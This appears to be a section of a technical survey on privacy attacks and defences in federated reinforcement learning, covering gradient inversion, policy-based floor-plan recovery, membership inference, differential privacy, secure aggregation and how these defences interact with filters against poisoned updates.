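An agent doesn't share its trajectories, but it computes its update from them, so anyone who sees the update can try to infer them. The adversary in this section is passive. It may be the server or another agent, and it follows the protocol while trying to infer what the other agents experienced. Because it sends no false updates, filters designed to catch them can't detect it.

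### From a gradient back to an action

Suppose a heating controller with a softmax policy chooses off, low and high with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It chooses low once and gets a reward of −2. With no baseline, its gradient is

−2 × (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) = (1, −1.4, 0.4)

The entry for low is the only negative one, so the server can infer that the controller took that action. The server also has the policy, so it can divide −1.4 by 1 − 0.3 to get the reward, −2. If the controller uses a baseline, the server gets the reward minus the baseline.

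With two actions, the gradient's signs are not enough to identify which one was taken. If the policy gives each action a probability of 0.5, a gradient of (0.5, −0.5) could come from action A with a reward of 1 or from action B with a reward of −1. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (Bhujel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to common neural-network policies, proving that the last layer's gradient from a single step identifies the action if there are at least three to choose from. With two, the attacker must also know whether the action turned out better or worse than expected. The method fails if the policy is completely certain of its choice, because the gradient is then zero.

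Averaging makes individual trajectories harder to recover. If the controller averages over 16 one-step trajectories, the server still receives only three entries, which always add up to zero, so it has two independent numbers from which to work out 16 actions and 16 rewards. Background knowledge can help the server infer more. In the earlier two-action example, an agent reported 0.375 after four draws. A server that knows the number of draws and the two rewards can work out that three draws were A, but not which three.

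Other agents see less than the server. They can calculate the average gradient from the change in the shared policy and subtract their own contribution. In a federation of two, this gives the other agent's exact gradient, but in a federation of ten it gives only the average of the other nine.

### Gradient inversion

A neural network's gradient can also reveal the state. A unit in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds a bias. For a single step, the gradient for each weight equals the gradient for the bias times that input. If the controller sends gradients of 0.2 for the bias and 3.8, 0.8 and 1.4 for the weights, dividing the weight gradients by 0.2 shows that the office was at 19 degrees, it was 4 degrees outside, and the time was seven o'clock. If the gradient covers 100 hours, the same division gives only a weighted mix of 100 sets of readings.

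This division doesn't recover a whole camera image from a convolutional network, which applies the same weights to many parts of the image. The attacker can instead start with a random image, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the image until that gradient matches the real one. Researchers first developed this method, called gradient inversion, for image classifiers, where the unknowns are an image and its label.

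Reinforcement learning adds more unknowns. In Q-learning, the gradient from one step is

(Q(s,a) − y) ∇Q(s,a), where y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

The reward r and the next state s′ affect the gradient only through the target y, which is r plus γ times the value of s′. If γ = 0.9 and y = 10, the reward could be 1 and the next state's value 10, or the reward could be 10 and the next state's value 0. He and Anle (2025), in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, use the term pseudo-solutions for reconstructions that match the gradient but not the real data.

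In reinforcement learning, consecutive camera frames usually show the same room from nearly the same position, so a gradient from one frame also gives the attacker clues about the next. An attacker with a similar simulator can also generate its own trajectories, compute their gradients, and train a network to reconstruct trajectories from gradients.

### Reconstructing rooms, games and robot states

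In *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots*, Li, Ding and Zhao (2023) inverted gradients from single steps in 120 simulated rooms. They identified the action correctly in all 240 samples and, for REINFORCE, recovered the return almost exactly. The recovered colour images were typically off by roughly 9% of the brightness range for a deep Q-network and 14% for REINFORCE. The networks were untrained, so these results apply most directly to the start of training.

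He and Anle tested larger batches on a trained Q-network. Their attack penalises reconstructions with unusual states, rewards outside the allowed range, or next states that a learned model of the environment doesn't predict. The model also helps separate the reward from the next state, because once the attacker has s and a, the model predicts s′ and the reward follows from y.

For a single sample from the video game Pong, the mean squared error of the reconstructed state was 0.000008. With more than three samples, the attack often produced mostly noise, and with ten the error was 0.044. On Hopper, where the state is a short list of numbers, the error was only 0.0003 with ten samples.

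The attacker needs some real data for these penalties. About 2,000 to 3,000 samples were enough, out of a million in the training set, but estimating the typical state from only 500 made the results worse than using no estimate. He and Anle also claim to prove that the best reconstruction always has a reward within the allowed range. This is not true in general, because a penalty only pulls the reward towards the range. If a reward of 2 matches the gradient best and the upper limit is 1, minimising (r − 2)² + (r − 1)² gives r = 1.5.

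Bhujel and colleagues' attack, TRACE, uses the similarity between consecutive frames. They trained a network with 2.27 billion parameters on gradients from 108 simulated rooms and tested it on 12 others. Given eight consecutive single-step gradients, the network identified every action and reconstructed the images with a typical error of about 12%. Training the attack for PPO took about ten and a half hours on six high-end processors, but reconstructing each frame then took 4.5 milliseconds. A smaller version's error fell from about 23% with one gradient to 12% with eight.

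Averaging the gradients of neighbouring steps hides the robot's actions better than it hides the room. With groups of four consecutive steps, the attacker could still reconstruct the last frame of each group with an error of about 13%. The robot moves at most 25 centimetres or turns 15 degrees per step, so the frames in a group look similar. But the attacker could no longer identify individual actions, only estimate how often the robot took each one. An attacker trained on these averages estimated the proportions with 31% less error than a guess that all actions were equally common. With groups of eight, the reduction was 12%.

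An ordinary federated update mixes far more experience than the updates in these three studies, where the largest batch had ten samples. Sixteen pole-balancing trajectories, for example, can contain 8,000 steps. Running several local training steps before sending an update would probably make inversion harder still, because the agent computes each gradient at different parameters. The evidence that inversion works is therefore strong for systems that send a gradient after every step, but weak for those that send one update per large batch.

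### What a finished policy reveals

Every agent receives the policy, so protecting the updates doesn't protect information that the policy has memorised. In *How You Act Tells a Lot* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an agent learned to find its way around obstacles on a map. It still took the same route after all the obstacles were removed, which suggests it had memorised the original map.

Pan and colleagues recovered floor plans from navigation policies. Their attacker can query the policy and knows the possible states and actions, the rewards and where the agent may start. The attacker generates random floor plans, trains a policy for each, and keeps the plans whose policies behave most like the target policy. It then combines and alters these plans and repeats the training and selection. For agents trained with policy gradients, the average recovery rate was 95.83%.

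An attacker with a list of possible environments can instead train several policies in each one and record how well every policy performs across the list. The attacker then trains a classifier to predict, from a policy's performance, which environment it was trained in. Pan and colleagues used this method to identify the configurations of simulated robots.

A federated policy may be harder to attack this way if the agents' environments differ. Pan and colleagues suggest that policies that work well in many environments may leak less. A policy trained across ten houses is also less likely to memorise one floor plan, unless its inputs identify the house.

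Another attack, membership inference, tests whether a particular record was in the training data. If the record is a patient's treatment history, a positive answer could reveal which hospital treated the patient. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (Rio, Barlier and Colin, 2025) cites a 2023 attack by Gomrokchi and colleagues that could infer whether whole trajectories were in the training data. The attack only needed to query the policy, and it exploited the correlation between successive steps. Their result contradicts the view of Pan and colleagues that such tests don't apply to reinforcement learning because the agent collects its data during training.

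### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the result of training. Let D and D′ be two sets of trajectories that differ in only one trajectory. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set E of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. When δ = 0, including one trajectory makes any result at most about 2.7 times as likely if ε = 1, and at most about 22,000 times as likely if ε = 10.

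The usual method shortens any trajectory's gradient that is longer than a limit S, then adds random noise. If an agent averages 16 such gradients, adding or removing one changes the average by at most S/16. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the standard formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.61S for each parameter. In a policy with 390 parameters, the noise vector is about 12S long, while the average gradient is at most S long. Averaging over 30 agents reduces the noise to 2.2S, which is still more than twice the length of the longest possible gradient.

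He and Anle measured the downside of adding Gaussian noise to the gradients. They didn't state ε, so their results don't show how large that downside is for a particular privacy guarantee.

| Noise variance | Return, Hopper | Actions recovered, Hopper | Return, Walker2d | Actions recovered, Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 95.5 | 81% | 108.7 | 84% |
| 0.0001 | 90.5 | 78% | 101.7 | 80% |
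| 0.001 | 73.5 | 63% | 89.7 | 71% |
| 0.01 | 35 | 10% | 42.6 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 20.3 | 2% | 34.5 | 9% |

No noise level in the table both stopped the attack and preserved the return. On Hopper, the noise that cut action recovery to 10% also reduced the return by nearly two thirds. But this loss comes from protecting very small batches, and larger batches already make inversion harder.

Bhujel and colleagues tested noise with a formal privacy guarantee. Even at ε = 10, TRACE identified only about one action in five, no better than chance with five actions. They didn't measure how well the robots navigated after training with this noise. They also trained the attack on clean gradients, so an attacker who trained on noisy ones might do better. When the PPO agent instead sent only a tenth of the gradient's entries, TRACE still identified 99.9% of its actions.

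Privacy noise may reduce performance less if one trusted learner can see all the trajectories and add the noise once. Rio and colleagues report only a limited effect on performance for realistic values of ε in that setting. In their version of PPO, shortening the gradients also helps keep each new policy close to the last one, which PPO needs.

Their guarantee covers one trajectory per user, but in a federation all of an agent's trajectories may come from the same household. Hiding any one day's heating record doesn't hide a routine that the family follows every day. Protecting the whole household would require limiting the combined effect of all its trajectories over all rounds, which would take much more noise.

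The 2019 system by Zhuo and colleagues added noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to the Q-values its two agents exchanged. The paper calls this differential privacy but states no ε and sets no limit on the size of the Q-values. The reward for meeting the other agent was at least 50, so noise of this size may hide little. The agent that received rewards also sent its partner training targets that included each reward, without adding separate noise. Both tested versions used noise during training, so the results don't show how much it reduced performance.

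### Secure aggregation and encryption

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without learning any individual one. Each pair of agents agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the two-action example, the three gradients for θ_A were 0.375, 0.125 and 0.25. If agents 1 and 2 share the number 5, agents 1 and 3 share −2, and agents 2 and 3 share 7, they send:

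- Agent 1: 0.375 + 5 − 2 = 3.375
- Agent 2: 0.125 − 5 + 7 = 2.125
- Agent 3: 0.25 + 2 − 7 = −4.75

The sum is still 0.75. Real systems use random numbers from such a large range that a single message reveals nothing about the gradient behind it. They also need a way to remove the leftover random numbers if an agent drops out before sending its message.

Secure aggregation also reduces the noise needed for differential privacy. If the server sees only the sum, each of the 30 agents in the earlier example can add a small share of the noise. The noise in the average gradient is then about 0.4S long instead of 2.2S. This assumes that every agent adds its share and that the server doesn't collude with any of them.

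Homomorphic encryption achieves a similar result by letting the server add encrypted updates without decrypting them, but the server must not hold the key. In He and Anle's tests, encryption stopped the reconstruction and left the return on Hopper at 93.7, close to the 95.5 under the weakest noise. They call encryption insufficient for a perfect defence in the main text but effective in the appendix, and the second description fits the results better. Encryption also requires extra computation.

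Neither method hides the final policy, so attacks that recover a floor plan from it would still work. Differential privacy does limit what the policy reveals about any one trajectory.

### Why privacy makes filtering harder

A median or a filter needs the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. If a fourth agent sends a false gradient of −0.75 plus its random numbers, the server learns only that the sum is 0. It can't drop the false gradient, so it has to use a plain average, which a single attacker can control. Secure aggregation also prevents the server from checking how each agent's update would change the policy's behaviour.

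Privacy noise leaves the updates visible but makes false ones harder to recognise. In the earlier calculation, nine attackers among 30 agents could push the median about 0.56 standard deviations below the honest mean. If honest gradients have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.125, the median falls to 0.18. If the noise raises the standard deviation to 0.5, the same attack pushes the median to −0.03, and the policy learns the wrong action. A filter such as FedPG-BR would need a wider radius to keep the honest agents, but that would also let in more harmful false gradients.

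Protecting privacy and defending against poisoning don't always conflict. The guarantee that Liu and colleagues proved against poisoned data is based on differential privacy. But a malicious agent can ignore the limit on gradient length if nobody checks.

Cryptography can provide some checks without revealing the updates. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, covers zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. An agent could use one to prove that the magnitude of its hidden gradient is within a limit. With a limit of 0.5 in the two-action task, the attacker could no longer send −0.75, but it could still send −0.5, which would reduce the average to 0.0625, a quarter of the true gradient.

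Another option is to use secure aggregation within small groups and take the median of the group averages. Maity and Mitra's first robust rule for Q-learning worked with group averages, so it could be adapted to this. Larger groups hide each agent better, but the median then tolerates fewer attackers. With 30 agents, a median of individual updates can tolerate 14 attackers, while a median of group averages can tolerate four with groups of three and only two with groups of six.

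Fang and colleagues' voting method also works well with secure aggregation, because its guarantee holds even if each group uses a plain average. But the guarantee covers only a few attackers, and in tests with more, plain averaging inside the groups was not enough.

Secure hardware, which Google's newer keyboard system already uses, could avoid the trade-off by filtering updates without letting the server's operator read them. Participants would then have to trust the hardware and the program running on it.

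The reinforcement learning experiments described here test privacy noise and filters against false updates separately. Fan, Ganesh, Fang, Zheng and their colleagues all give the server every update without privacy noise, and the inversion studies include no agents that send false updates. The two sets of results can't be combined to predict the return of a federation that needs both defences, because the noise that defeats inversion would also change how well the filters work.
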